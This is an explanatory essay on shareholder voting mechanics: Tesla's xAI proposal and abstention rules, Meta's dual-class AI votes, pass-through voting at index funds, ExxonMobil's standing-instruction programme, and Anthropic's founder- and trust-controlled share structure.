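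## Shareholder votes on AI at Tesla and Meta

Like Compound, listed companies let anyone buy votes. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on whether the carmaker should invest in xAI, the AI company of its chief executive, Elon Musk. In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on two proposals about AI and data. All three proposals failed. Tesla's received more votes for than against, but Tesla counts abstentions as votes against. Meta's had no chance because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

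### How a company counts votes

An ordinary share carries one vote. The company sets a record date some weeks before the meeting, and whoever owns a share on that date may vote it. Meta's record date in 2026 was 1 April and its meeting was on 27 May, so someone who sold her shares on 2 April could still vote them.

Few shareholders attend the meeting. Most fill in a proxy card, on paper or online, which authorises people chosen by the company to cast their votes as instructed. If a shareholder signs the card but marks no choices, these proxies normally vote as the board recommends.

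Most individuals hold their shares through a broker, which asks them how to vote. (A fund's manager usually votes the fund's shares.) If a customer doesn't answer, the broker may vote on routine matters such as the choice of auditor, but not on directors, pay or shareholder proposals. Companies report these unvoted shares as broker non-votes. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 212.9 million of them on every item at the company's meeting except the choice of auditor. These shares still count towards the quorum.

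Votes to elect directors or approve a merger are binding. Most shareholder proposals are advisory, so the board may decline to act on one even if every shareholder supports it.

A shareholder can also mark "abstain", and companies differ in how they treat this. Let F be the votes for a proposal, A the votes against and B the abstentions. Where abstentions are ignored, the proposal passes when F > A. Where they count as opposition, it passes only when

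F > A + B

Neither formula counts shareholders who don't return the proxy card, so under the second rule abstaining hurts a proposal more than not voting at all.

### Tesla's vote on xAI

A shareholder made the proposal, arguing that the two companies' work fitted together and that Tesla's cars already used Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to PRI's *Board Authorization of an Investment in xA at Tesla MotorsI*, it asked the board to authorise an investment "in an amount and form deemed appropriate by the Board", so even a unanimous vote in favour would have left the price and terms to the directors.

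Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the proposal because it did not think shareholders should decide the matter. It listed the board's recommendation as "undetermined".

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reports that Tesla's filing listed 1.06 billion votes for the investment, 916.3 million against and more than 473 million abstentions.

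| Treatment of abstentions | Votes for | Votes counted | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.06 billion | 1.98 billion | 53.6% |
| Counted as opposition | 1.06 billion | 2.45 billion | 43.3% |

Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed by about 330 million votes. It would have passed if the shareholders who abstained had not voted at all. Some of them may not have known that abstaining had the same effect as voting no.

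The xAI vote drew more than twice as many abstentions as any other item that year. One reason may be that the board made no clear recommendation. Musk's own shares may be another. He owned roughly 15% of Tesla, and Texas law allowed him to vote on his own pay package and on other proposals, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package*. Since 2.45 billion shares took part in the xAI vote, 15% of all shares must have been at least 367 million.

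The published totals don't show how Musk voted his shares. If he voted for the investment, at least 57% of the other votes, excluding abstentions, were against it. If he abstained, he accounted for more than three quarters of the abstentions, which the bylaws counted as votes against funding his own company. The 54% therefore doesn't reliably show what Tesla's other shareholders wanted.

In January 2026 Tesla committed $2 billion to xAI anyway, according to TBPN Digest's *Tesla invests 2b in xAI despite shareholder vote rejection* (2026). The board was free to do this because the vote was advisory, and it could point out that more votes had been cast for the investment than against it.

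Tesla treated another proposal from the same meeting differently. It elects only a third of its directors each year, and shareholders asked it to elect all of them annually. The proposal passed by 1,328 million votes to 1,119 million, or 54%, according to UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on Denholm’s re-election* (2026). The board did not follow it with a binding proposal. Tesla explained that changing its governing documents requires the support of two thirds of all outstanding shares. At the turnout of its next meeting, in December 2026, that would have been about 91% of the votes cast. A binding proposal would therefore probably fail, but that does little to justify not holding the vote.

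Shareholders who feel ignored can vote against the directors. ISS, a rival of Glass Lewis, criticized the board's response on annual elections, and both firms recommended voting against the chair, Robyn Denholm. She was re-elected with 75.6% of the vote, compared with 95.6% for Musk, according to Tesla Mag's *95,6 % pour Elon Musk, 75,6 % pour Robyn Denholm* (2026).

### When staying away counts as a no

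Tesla is also discussing a combination with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Denholm told the December meeting that the two had not reached an agreement and might never do so, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that a deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares. This approval quorum of 50% is twice Berlin's, and it means that not voting would have the same effect as voting no, unlike in the xAI vote.

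*Tesla Aktie* (2026), a German analysis, calculates that a merger would need yes votes from about 1.98 billion of Tesla's roughly 3.95 billion shares. Shareholders cast about 2.91 billion votes in the December election of directors. Brokers held another 379 million shares without voting instructions, and about 660 million were not represented. At that turnout, a merger would need about 68% of the votes cast.

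A new programme may reduce the number of unused votes. Small investors on certain platforms can now give Tesla a standing instruction on how to cast their votes at future meetings, which applies until they withdraw it. According to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role* (2026), they can choose to vote as the board recommends on everything, or on everything except contested director elections and certain transactions, including mergers. They can override the instruction at any meeting. The Standard's *Tesla asks shareholders to re-elect Musk, Denholm and Straubel* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, told Tesla in a letter that it would not object.

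Suppose the owners of all 379 million uninstructed shares chose the first option and the board recommended a merger. The merger would need only 55% of the other votes, down from 68%. Many of those owners will never sign up, and some will choose the second option. But neither option lets an investor vote against the board automatically, a limit similar to that of the proxy forms at Pedernales. Tesla's version is fairer because owners can see each recommendation before the vote and override it, but it still adds votes only to the board's side.

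Casting unused votes in the same proportions as everyone else's would be more neutral. Tesla already does this with about 424 million shares that Musk will receive only if he meets certain targets. On an ordinary proposal, this doesn't change the ratio of yes to no votes. It would still help a merger pass, because a merger needs a fixed number of yes votes and this adds to them.

### Meta's two AI proposals

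Meta's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg owns only 13% to 14% of all shares, but he owns nearly all the Class B shares, which gives him 60.8% of the votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

He could keep control with fewer. If one person holds all the ten-vote shares, and they make up a fraction f of the total, that person has a majority when

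10f > 1 − f

or when f exceeds one eleventh, about 9.1%.

Two of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta in May 2026 concerned AI. The National Legal and Policy Center, an activist group, asked for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using other people's data to develop AI, how Meta reduced those risks, and how it measured its success. The board answered that Meta already reviewed privacy risks and published explanations of how it used data. The other proposal asked for a data protection assessment of Meta's AI chatbots.

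A newsletter, corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, estimated how the other shareholders voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's 3,419 million votes from the opposition. For the report on data, this reduces the votes against from 4,447 million to 1,028 million. With 504 million votes in favour, support among the other shareholders was

504/(504 + 1,028) = 32.9%

The calculation leaves out abstentions and assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares as the board recommended. The table gives the same estimate for the second AI proposal and for three proposals about the company's own governance.

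| Proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data usage | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |

Universal Asset Owners' *Meta's AGM and the ceiling of stewardship* (2026) reported that the chatbot proposal had won about 27%. Meta's filing and Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) both show that this figure belongs to the proposal on executive pay. Winning 27% of all votes would have meant that nearly nine in ten outside votes supported the chatbot proposal, but almost four in five opposed it.

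Higher turnout could not have changed any of these results. Outside shareholders cast about 70% of their votes on the AI proposals. Even if they had cast all their votes in favour, support would have reached only 39.2%. At Tesla, by contrast, the abstentions alone were more than enough to change the outcome.

Even so, both AI proposals would still have failed if each of Zuckerberg's shares had carried only one vote, while the other three proposals would have passed. His extra votes also did not decide the vote on John Elkann, a director who had attended at least 70% of his meetings when most colleagues had attended at least 75%. Only 44.6% of outside votes supported Elkann, by corpgov's estimate, but Zuckerberg's shares would have raised his support to about 55% even with one vote each. The extra votes do mean that the other shareholders cannot remove a director unless Zuckerberg agrees.

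The proposal to publish results by share class would have made corpgov's subtraction unnecessary. The board replied that Meta already discloses who owns its shares, so investors can assess the results themselves. This is largely true, but investors still have to assume how Zuckerberg voted, and Meta could easily remove that doubt.

### Should a founder or a board be able to overrule the vote?

Meta's board argues that the share structure lets the company plan for the long term, and that independent directors protect the other shareholders. AI makes this argument more plausible, because developing it takes years of heavy spending before anyone knows whether it will be profitable. According to NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, which proposed one vote per share, alarm over AI spending reduced Meta's market value by $214 billion in October 2025. Directors who depended on those investors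 for their seats might have cut the budget. Outside shareholders also bought their shares knowing Zuckerberg was in control.

NorthStar cites the same fall as evidence that he needs more supervision. He lost about $29 billion, while other shareholders lost about $185 billion. Losing $29 billion is still a strong reason to be careful, so his interests on spending probably overlap with those of other owners more than his votes suggest. They overlap much less on how much power he should have, where 85% of outside votes went against him. NorthStar proposed phasing out the extra votes over about seven years. This seems a reasonable compromise for a company founded in 2004, but the board defended the present structure in its reply and didn't address the timetable.

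There are also good reasons to keep shareholder proposals advisory. Directors can examine a company's accounts and negotiate a price, while most shareholders will have read no more than a page. The xAI proposal named no price, so a binding yes vote would have committed Tesla to a purchase on unknown terms, and a binding no vote might have stopped it from accepting good ones. Binding votes on many such questions would also give an active minority more ways to direct the company.

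A board can use an advisory vote when it likes the result and ignore it otherwise. This was a particular problem with xAI because Musk had an interest on both sides of the deal, which gave shareholders more reason than usual to doubt the directors' independence. It would have been better for the board to negotiate first and then hold a binding vote on the final terms among shareholders other than Musk. They would have known the price, and his votes could not have decided the outcome.

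### AI proposals in the 2026 season

About 300 shareholder proposals reached a vote at the large US companies in the S&P 500 in 2026, down 18% from 2025 and 43% from 2024, according to EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026). Corporate governance proposals averaged 33% support, and environmental and social proposals averaged 15%.

AI accounted for only a few of these votes. Universal Asset Owners, citing a count by the data firm Boardroom Alpha, lists eight AI proposals at four US companies by late May. One at IBM, which asked for a report on bias in AI, won 2.4%. In 2025, support for AI proposals at Apple, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Lyft ranged from single digits to the low teens in percentage terms. Universal Asset Owners' conclusion that support was climbing relied on the mistaken 27% for Meta. The correct figures, 10.2% and 6.6%, are no higher than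 the previous year's.

Headline figures are also hard to compare between companies. IBM has no founder with extra votes, so its 2.4% reflects ordinary investors' views of that proposal. Meta's founder does have extra votes, and the proposal that received 10.2% overall had the support of about a third among outside shareholders. Investors seem to judge AI proposals individually, and some requests for information get substantial support but fall far short of a majority. The xAI proposal won much more support than any of these, but it asked a company to spend more on AI, while the others asked for reports on AI's risks.

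Companies are also gaining ways to keep proposals off the ballot. In November 2025 the SEC stepped back from ruling on companies' requests to exclude proposals. According to As You Sow's *Tesla Inc* (2025), a 2025 Texas law lets companies registered there require anyone filing a proposal to hold at least $1 million of shares, or 3% of the company, and to solicit support from 67% of shareholders. For Tesla, 3% was then worth about $30 billion.

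Tesla's shareholders voted down proposals that would have made the company consult them before using such powers (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*, 2025). A year later its ballot contained no shareholder proposals, though the law may not be the reason. SpaceX went further when it listed its shares in June 2026, with extra votes for Musk and a bylaw that opts out of shareholder proposals. Manesh, in *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out* (2026), expects other companies to copy the opt-out.

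## Returning votes to the people whose money is in the funds

Many people own part of Tesla or Meta through an index fund, which buys the shares on a published list such as the S&P 500 instead of picking companies. The fund is the shareholder, so its manager, not the investors, votes at company meetings. Since 2022 the largest managers have begun to offer programmes, called voting choice or pass-through voting, that let investors choose how the fund votes the shares behind their money.

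### From saver to proxy adviser

Most savers delegate their votes several times without noticing. An employee pays into a retirement plan, and the employer picks the funds on offer. The fund's manager leaves the voting to an in-house stewardship team, which often buys research from a proxy adviser such as ISS or Glass Lewis. Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos, in *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, argue that concentrating votes in this way moves agency costs around without removing them. (Their company sells software for proxy voting.)

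Three index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together own about 20% of the average S&P 500 company. Combined, they are the largest shareholder in nearly 90% of S&P 500 companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *In Exxon’s Texas Move, Asset Manager Clout Eclipses Proxy Firms*. If owners vote 80% of a company's shares, that 20% stake gives the three managers a quarter of the votes. When they agree, they need only a third of the remaining votes to win.

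*The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposing complaints about this power. Some critics thought the managers did too little, since rivals that track the same index share the benefit of any monitoring a manager pays for. Vanguard alone faces about 170,000 votes a year at 13,000 companies. Others thought the managers did too much, especially after they backed proposals on climate change. In 2022 a group of conservative senators proposed a law requiring index fund managers to vote as their investors instructed. Two years later, eleven states sued the three managers over their climate policies. Offering the votes to investors was a way to address both complaints.

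### How investors choose a policy

BlackRock opened its programme to institutions, such as pension funds, in January 2022. An institution can apply its own voting policy to its share of a fund, or pick one of sixteen policies written by ISS, Glass Lewis or a smaller adviser, Egan-Jones. Clients whose shares BlackRock holds in a separate account can also decide individual votes. In February 2024 BlackRock extended the programme, with a shorter list of policies, to more than three million US accounts invested in one of its S&P 500 funds. BlackRock's stewardship team votes on behalf of everyone who doesn't choose.

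Vanguard started in 2023 and mainly serves individuals. An investor logs in to a Vanguard account, or to a separate website if another broker holds the fund, and selects one of five policies. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* explains that the selection then applies to all the investor's participating funds in that account, and that the investor can change it at any time. The options are:

- the fund's own policy, which Vanguard's stewardship teams apply
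- the recommendation of each company's board
- Egan-Jones's "wealth-focused" policy, which rejects environmental and social proposals unless they directly contribute to revenue
- Glass Lewis's ESG policy, which emphasises environmental, social and governance risks
- mirror voting, which splits the investor's shares in roughly the same proportions as other shareholders' votes

If an investor chooses nothing, the fund's own policy applies.

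| Programme and date | Eligible | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, February 2024 | $2.6 trillion | $598 billion | 23% |
| BlackRock, March 2026 | $3.63 trillion | $851 billion | 23% |
| Vanguard, end of 2024 | over 1 million people invited | over 40,000 people | about 4% |
| Vanguard, eight funds, 2025 season | $268 billion | about $7.5 billion | 2.8% |

BlackRock's figures show that the money in its programme grew by more than 40% in two years, but only because more money became eligible. BlackRock's *Investment Stewardship Voting Spotlight*, which covers the year to June 2026, gives a newer total of $923 billion. Most of BlackRock's clients are institutions, which have staff to read voting policies, so its higher take-up is weak evidence about ordinary savers, who still depend on whoever runs their pension fund.

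More than 80,000 Vanguard investors had chosen a voting policy by the 2025 season, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025). Vanguard (2025) said it was on track to pass 10% participation, but that figure counted only clients who held their funds in Vanguard's own brokerage accounts. People who invest through other brokers take part much less. Nearly 22 million people were eligible by the end of 2025, so even 4% participation would mean about 880,000 people choosing a policy. In Vanguard's research, 57% of investors said they wanted to take part, so evidently many people who like the idea of voting don't choose a policy.

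### What Vanguard's investors chose

Brav and colleagues made the first detailed study of such a programme. They collected Vanguard's voting records for eight funds, covering 12,769 proposals at shareholder meetings between July 2024 and June 2025. Regulatory filings showed how many shares each fund had voted under each policy.

These filings don't reveal how many investors took part, because an investor who deliberately picks Vanguard's own policy looks the same as one who does nothing. The researchers solved this with a second set of figures, in which Vanguard disclosed what participants had chosen. Let r be the share of a fund's assets whose owners took part, v the share of those assets assigned to Vanguard's policy, and s the share of the whole fund voted under that policy. Then

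s = rv + (1 − r), so r = (1 − s)/(1 − v)

Across the eight funds, s was 98.16% and v was 35%, which gives a participation rate of 2.8%.

| Policy | Share of participating assets | Proposals on which it differed from Vanguard's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's own | 35% | – |
| Board's recommendation | 24% | 1.1% |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | 23% | 4.7% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 18% | 28.3% |
| Mirror voting | 0.5% | – |

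Investors holding more than a third of the participating money chose Vanguard's policy, which would have applied anyway. The board's recommendation was almost the same as Vanguard's policy in practice. On a typical proposal, only about 6% of the participating assets would have been voted differently from Vanguard's policy, which is less than 0.2% of all the money in the funds.

Even investors with a clear reason to choose a voting policy mostly did not choose one. In Vanguard's ESG fund, investors holding only 4.9% of the assets made a choice, and 80% of those assets went to the Glass Lewis ESG policy. Vanguard's ordinary policy applied to the rest, although it differed from the Glass Lewis policy on 27.8% of the proposals the fund voted on. Some of the investors who did not choose may have cared which companies the fund owned but not how it voted, but many probably assumed that an ESG fund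 already followed an ESG voting policy.

Investors who do choose a policy may not know what they are getting. Under the ESG policy, Glass Lewis opposes reappointing any auditor that has served a company for twenty years or more, so it disagreed with Vanguard on 43.9% of auditor votes. Investors would have to read deep into the guidelines to find this rule. The researchers also examined 1,014 director votes on which Glass Lewis's ESG and standard policies differed, and could not find a reason in the ESG guidelines for 350 of them.

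Some participants did not choose for themselves, because an employer that runs a retirement plan may pick the policy for its staff. The researchers suggest, somewhat cynically, that this may help explain why the board's recommendation was popular, since a company's managers have an obvious reason to prefer it.

### What would happen if everyone chose

To see what a much larger programme might do, the researchers took 132 close votes (40% to 60% support) from the 2025 season. They assumed that all of Vanguard's investors took part and chose policies in the same proportions as the existing participants. Fourteen results would have changed, or sixteen counting two at Tesla in 2024.

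One was a vote on executive pay at CoStar, a property data company. Shareholders cast 202.8 million votes for the pay plan and 174.3 million against, so it passed with 53.8%. Vanguard voted nearly all of its 66.5 million shares in favour. Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis, applying the policies on Vanguard's menu, both opposed the plan. If 41% of Vanguard's shares had followed those two policies, about 27 million votes would have switched from for to against, and support would have dropped to 46.5%.

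If voting choice had covered all of Vanguard's shares and investors had participated at the actual rate of 2.8%, support would have been only about 0.2 percentage points lower. Investors holding about 52% of Vanguard's assets would have had to take part to reverse the result.

The simulation also assumes that silent investors would choose as the early participants did. This is doubtful, and the researchers themselves think people who opt in probably hold more extreme views than the typical investor. The sixteen reversals are better read as an illustration of how much voting power is at stake than as a forecast.

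### Whether scattered votes help directors

Supporters see voting choice as a solution to the agency problem. An investor who thinks Vanguard is too generous on executive pay can vote differently without moving her money. Politicians and large clients also have less to gain from pressuring a manager that controls fewer votes.

Critics answer that directors listen to the big fund managers because their votes come in large blocks. A shareholder campaigning against a board can meet with a few stewardship teams but not with a million savers. A fund manager with fewer votes also has less reason to study companies. UAO Research's *When the index manager stops being your proxy* (2026) describes the fear that company management will regain power over shareholders as votes are spread among more people.

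The simulation by Brav and colleagues supports this fear only in part. Twelve of the sixteen reversals went against the board and four in its favour. In each case, scattering the votes hurt the side Vanguard had backed. That side was usually the board in 2025, but in 2024 Vanguard had supported two challenges to Tesla's board, and both would have failed. The simulation counts only votes, so it can't show whether directors would make fewer concessions in private if they no longer feared losing a large block.

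It also matters who receives the votes. At Vanguard, 41% of participating assets followed a policy run by a proxy adviser. Fund managers have a legal duty to act in their investors' interests and must disclose their votes. Most proxy advisers owe no such duty, and they usually earn a flat fee however well they design a policy. They can still do the work well. Egan-Jones, for example, was 11 percentage points more likely to oppose a pay plan when the chief executive's pay was unusually high for the company's size, industry and performance. But investors who distrust Vanguard have little reason to assume that an adviser they don't know will serve them better.

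The menus also make investors accept one policy's positions on every subject. In May 2026 ExxonMobil, the oil company, asked shareholders to approve moving its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Vanguard's *ExxonMobil redomiciliation* (2026) shows that the ESG policy was the only one on its menu that produced a definite vote against the move. An investor who opposed the move had to accept that policy's positions on auditors too. Brav and colleagues suggest offering policies for a few subjects and leaving all other votes with the manager. An investor who cared only about environmental and social questions, which made up less than 2% of votes in 2024, could then delegate those separately. This would give investors a choice they could understand and leave the manager with most of its influence.

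The evidence so far best fits the second objection, that voting choice changes little because few people use it. It helps the few investors who have strong views, and at its present scale it probably does little harm to anyone else. It has not yet done much to reduce the concentration of voting power that led managers to introduce it.

### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

People who hold shares directly already have votes, but most of those votes go unused. Individuals own about 40% of ExxonMobil, compared with 15% to 30% of most similar companies. They voted only about a quarter of these shares at its 2025 meeting, according to Winston & Strawn's *ExxonMobil’s Game Changer* (2025). The proportion of individuals who voted may have been even lower, since people with large holdings have more reason to vote. The shares that individuals didn't vote made up about 30% of the company, more than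 the 22% held by the three big index managers.

In September 2025 ExxonMobil invited its retail shareholders to give it a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. They can exclude contested director elections and major transactions such as mergers. SEC rules normally stop a shareholder from granting a proxy for more than one annual meeting, but SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against the programme, according to Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*.

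The relief came with safeguards. Enrolment is voluntary and free to cancel, and shareholders still receive the documents for each meeting and can override the instruction by voting themselves. ExxonMobil must remind them every year that they have enrolled. Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025) adds that they get another reminder before a contested election. These terms are much better than those Pedernales members had when they signed proxies.

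However, cancelling has no effect on a meeting for which the company has already filed its proxy statement (McGuireWoods, 2025). In 2026 ExxonMobil published its proxy statement seven weeks before the meeting. A shareholder who read it, disliked the board's advice and cancelled would still have had her shares voted with the board unless she also voted herself.

Two lawsuits followed. In October 2025 a pension fund accused ExxonMobil's board of trying to "weaponize retail shareholder apathy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program* (2025). In December a Florida fund argued that the programme broke federal and New Jersey law by collecting a block of votes that would support the board indefinitely (Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters' Retirement System, 2025). ExxonMobil asked the court to dismiss that case. BFA, the fund's law firm,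 lists it as pending on its page *Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters' Retirement System v. Exxon Mobil Corp*.

New York City's comptroller proposed that ExxonMobil add options independent of the board to its retail voting program, possibly including one to vote against management every time. The proposal won 23.5% of the vote in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). The shareholders enrolled in the program were far too few to have caused the defeat. By 1 March, more than 100,000 had enrolled, with over 3% of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026).

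A larger enrolment could change that. Suppose that institutions vote all their shares and that enrolled shareholders had not been voting before. Owners of about 70% of the company then cast their own votes. With 3% enrolled, opponents of the board need about 52% of those votes to win. If the owners of the remaining 30% all enrolled, opponents would need more than 71%.

Davis Polk, the law firm that helped ExxonMobil design the programme, presents it as a complement to voting choice, which already lets some fund investors follow the board. But Vanguard's participants had four other options, and those who chose to follow the board held only 24% of the participants' money. ExxonMobil's participants have no other option, so we can't tell from enrolment how many would prefer one. The comptroller's proposal would have cost the company little and made the programme much easier to defend.

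### What to do with silent owners' votes

Since nearly all fund investors give no voting instructions, the default matters more than the range of options they are offered. One of the two Tesla proposals from 2024 shows how much the default matters. It called on the company to replace its supermajority rules with simple majorities. The board opposed it and Vanguard supported it. It received 1,226 million of 2,310 million votes, or 53.1%, counting abstentions.

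Vanguard's funds held about 221 million of those votes, almost all for investors who had made no choice. The table shows how the vote would have gone under other defaults, assuming that none of these investors had made a choice and that everyone else voted the same way.

| Default for silent owners | Votes for (millions) | Votes counted (millions) | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's policy | 1,226 | 2,310 | 53.1% | Passes |
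| Board's recommendation | 1,005 | 2,310 | 43.5% | Fails |
| Mirrored votes | 1,111 | 2,310 | 48.1% | Fails |
| No vote | 1,005 | 2,089 | 48.1% | Fails |

The proposal passed only because Vanguard's policy was the default. Mirroring other shareholders' votes gives the same percentage as not voting, because neither changes the balance of those votes.

More generally, let w be the silent owners' share of the votes and x the support among everyone else. If the default adds all the silent votes to the yes side, a proposal passes when w + (1 − w)x exceeds one half. If it adds them all to the no side, (1 − w)x must exceed one half. The default therefore decides the result whenever

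(1/2 − w)/(1 − w) < x < 1/(2(1 − w))

In the Tesla vote, silent owners held 9.6% of the votes, so the default would have decided the result if support among the other votes was between 44.7% and 55.3%. If silent owners hold 20% of the votes, the range widens to between 37.5% and 62.5%, which includes most contested votes.

Brav and colleagues favour keeping the fund manager's voting policy as the default, as long as investors can easily opt out. This seems right for index funds, since the manager at least has a duty to investors and some knowledge of the companies. The board's recommendation would be a worse default, because it would give directors extra votes on their own pay and re-election. The two defaults would usually produce the same vote, since Vanguard sided with the board on nearly 99% of all proposals. But on the more contentious proposals, where ISS opposed management, Vanguard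 voted against the board about one time in ten.

Mirroring or withholding the votes would reduce the manager's power without giving it to the board. It would also help an active minority. If a fund casts 20 of every 100 votes against a proposal, the proposal's supporters need more than 50 of the other 80 to win, but if the fund stays neutral, more than 40 is enough.

Regulators have suggested another default, which would cast the votes of investors who don't choose a policy in the same proportions as the votes of those who do. At Vanguard's participation rate, investors who chose a policy would then direct about 36 dollars' worth of votes for every dollar they had invested.

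## Anthropic's share structure: control by founders and a trust

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and sold the public about $81 billion of shares. Its seven founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters, so public shareholders would lose any such vote against them even if every one took part. Index fund managers, who can swing close votes at other companies with the shares of silent investors, cannot do so at Anthropic. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board.

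### Five classes of shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, describes five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*; Financial Express).

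| Class | Economic rights | Votes | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | The public, the founders and other investors |
| F | None | 50.1% of the general vote | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders |
| T | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| N | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google |
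| E | None | Only on certain limited matters | Employees other than the founders |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. Some of the largest owners have no general votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N. Anthropic's public benefit fund, with about 5%, also holds Class N. Suppliers such as Google have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing. These contracts could give them influence without votes, although Zinner points out that their existence doesn't show anyone has used them that way.

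The founders' share was a late addition. The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the trust alone, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

### How seven founders cast one vote

Founder LLC's seven members are Dario Amodei (Anthropic's chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (its president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, any four of them can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote.

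If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC votes the share in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders vote, so those shareholders decide the question. With seven members, this can happen on a yes-or-no question only if somebody abstains. It becomes more likely once a founder leaves, because the remaining six can split evenly.

The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it lapses once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, each founder's departure leaves the same power with fewer people, and if only three remain, two of them can direct it.

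The founders could have given themselves extra votes per share, as Zuckerberg has at Meta, but each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Together they own about 22% of the Class A shares. If those shares carried ten votes each and the founders gave away 80% of them as ordinary one-vote shares, they would keep about 4.5%, half of the 9.1% they would need for a majority of votes. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote however many shares the founders own. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how to vote the Class F share.

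### Why turnout cannot change the result

A bloc with 50.1% of the votes wins at any turnout, because the threshold t/(1 + t) never exceeds 50%.

The founders' real margin is larger because they also own Class A shares. Each founder's personal holding carries about 1.6% of all votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or 11.2% for the seven. If they vote together, they have 61.3%, almost the same as Zuckerberg's share at Meta. Everyone else has 38.7%. If a share t of those outside votes takes part and all of them oppose the founders, the founders' share of the votes cast is

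61.3/(61.3 + 38.7t)

| Turnout among outside votes | Votes against the founders, % of all votes | Founders' share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| 80% | 31.0% | 66.4% |
| 50% | 19.4% | 76.0% |

Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that Class A holders generally can't affect a result "regardless of how they vote". In the formula for the reward from voting, p is the chance that one vote decides the result. For an outside shareholder, p is zero unless the founders are deadlocked or divided, so it is usually sensible not to vote.

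This structure protects Anthropic from the kind of active minority that won at Compound. Someone who bought every share in Anthropic's $81 billion public offering would have only about 6.5% of the general vote. The company acknowledged in its prospectus that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer (a public bid to buy out shareholders) or the removal of directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

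The share structure also prevents a majority of outside shareholders from correcting a mistake. If the founders supported a bad merger, every other shareholder could vote against it and still lose. They could sell their shares, which would lower the price and might embarrass the founders but wouldn't stop the merger.

### An election to the board

Suppose outside shareholders think Anthropic is spending recklessly and nominate their own candidates for its seven-member board. The general vote fills only three seats, and the founders can choose all three directors. The trust uses its Class T share to choose the other four. Even if the founders deadlocked and the outsiders won all three general seats, the trust's directors would outnumber theirs by four to three.

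Investors had slightly more say before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that holders of voting preferred shares, which start-ups typically sell to their investors, elected one director. Holders of common shares elected the two Amodeis. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills all three seats.

The trust also can't fill a majority of board seats entirely by itself. Zinner notes that one of its four seats needs an additional approval, which leaves it one short. In early October the trust wasn't using its right to a majority, because one of its seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three trust directors and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive normally broke a tied vote.

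According to NDTV Profit, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. In October the charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops interprets this notice as a way to let the trust's directors intervene. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust would apparently have to do so through the board.

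### Trustees who choose their successors

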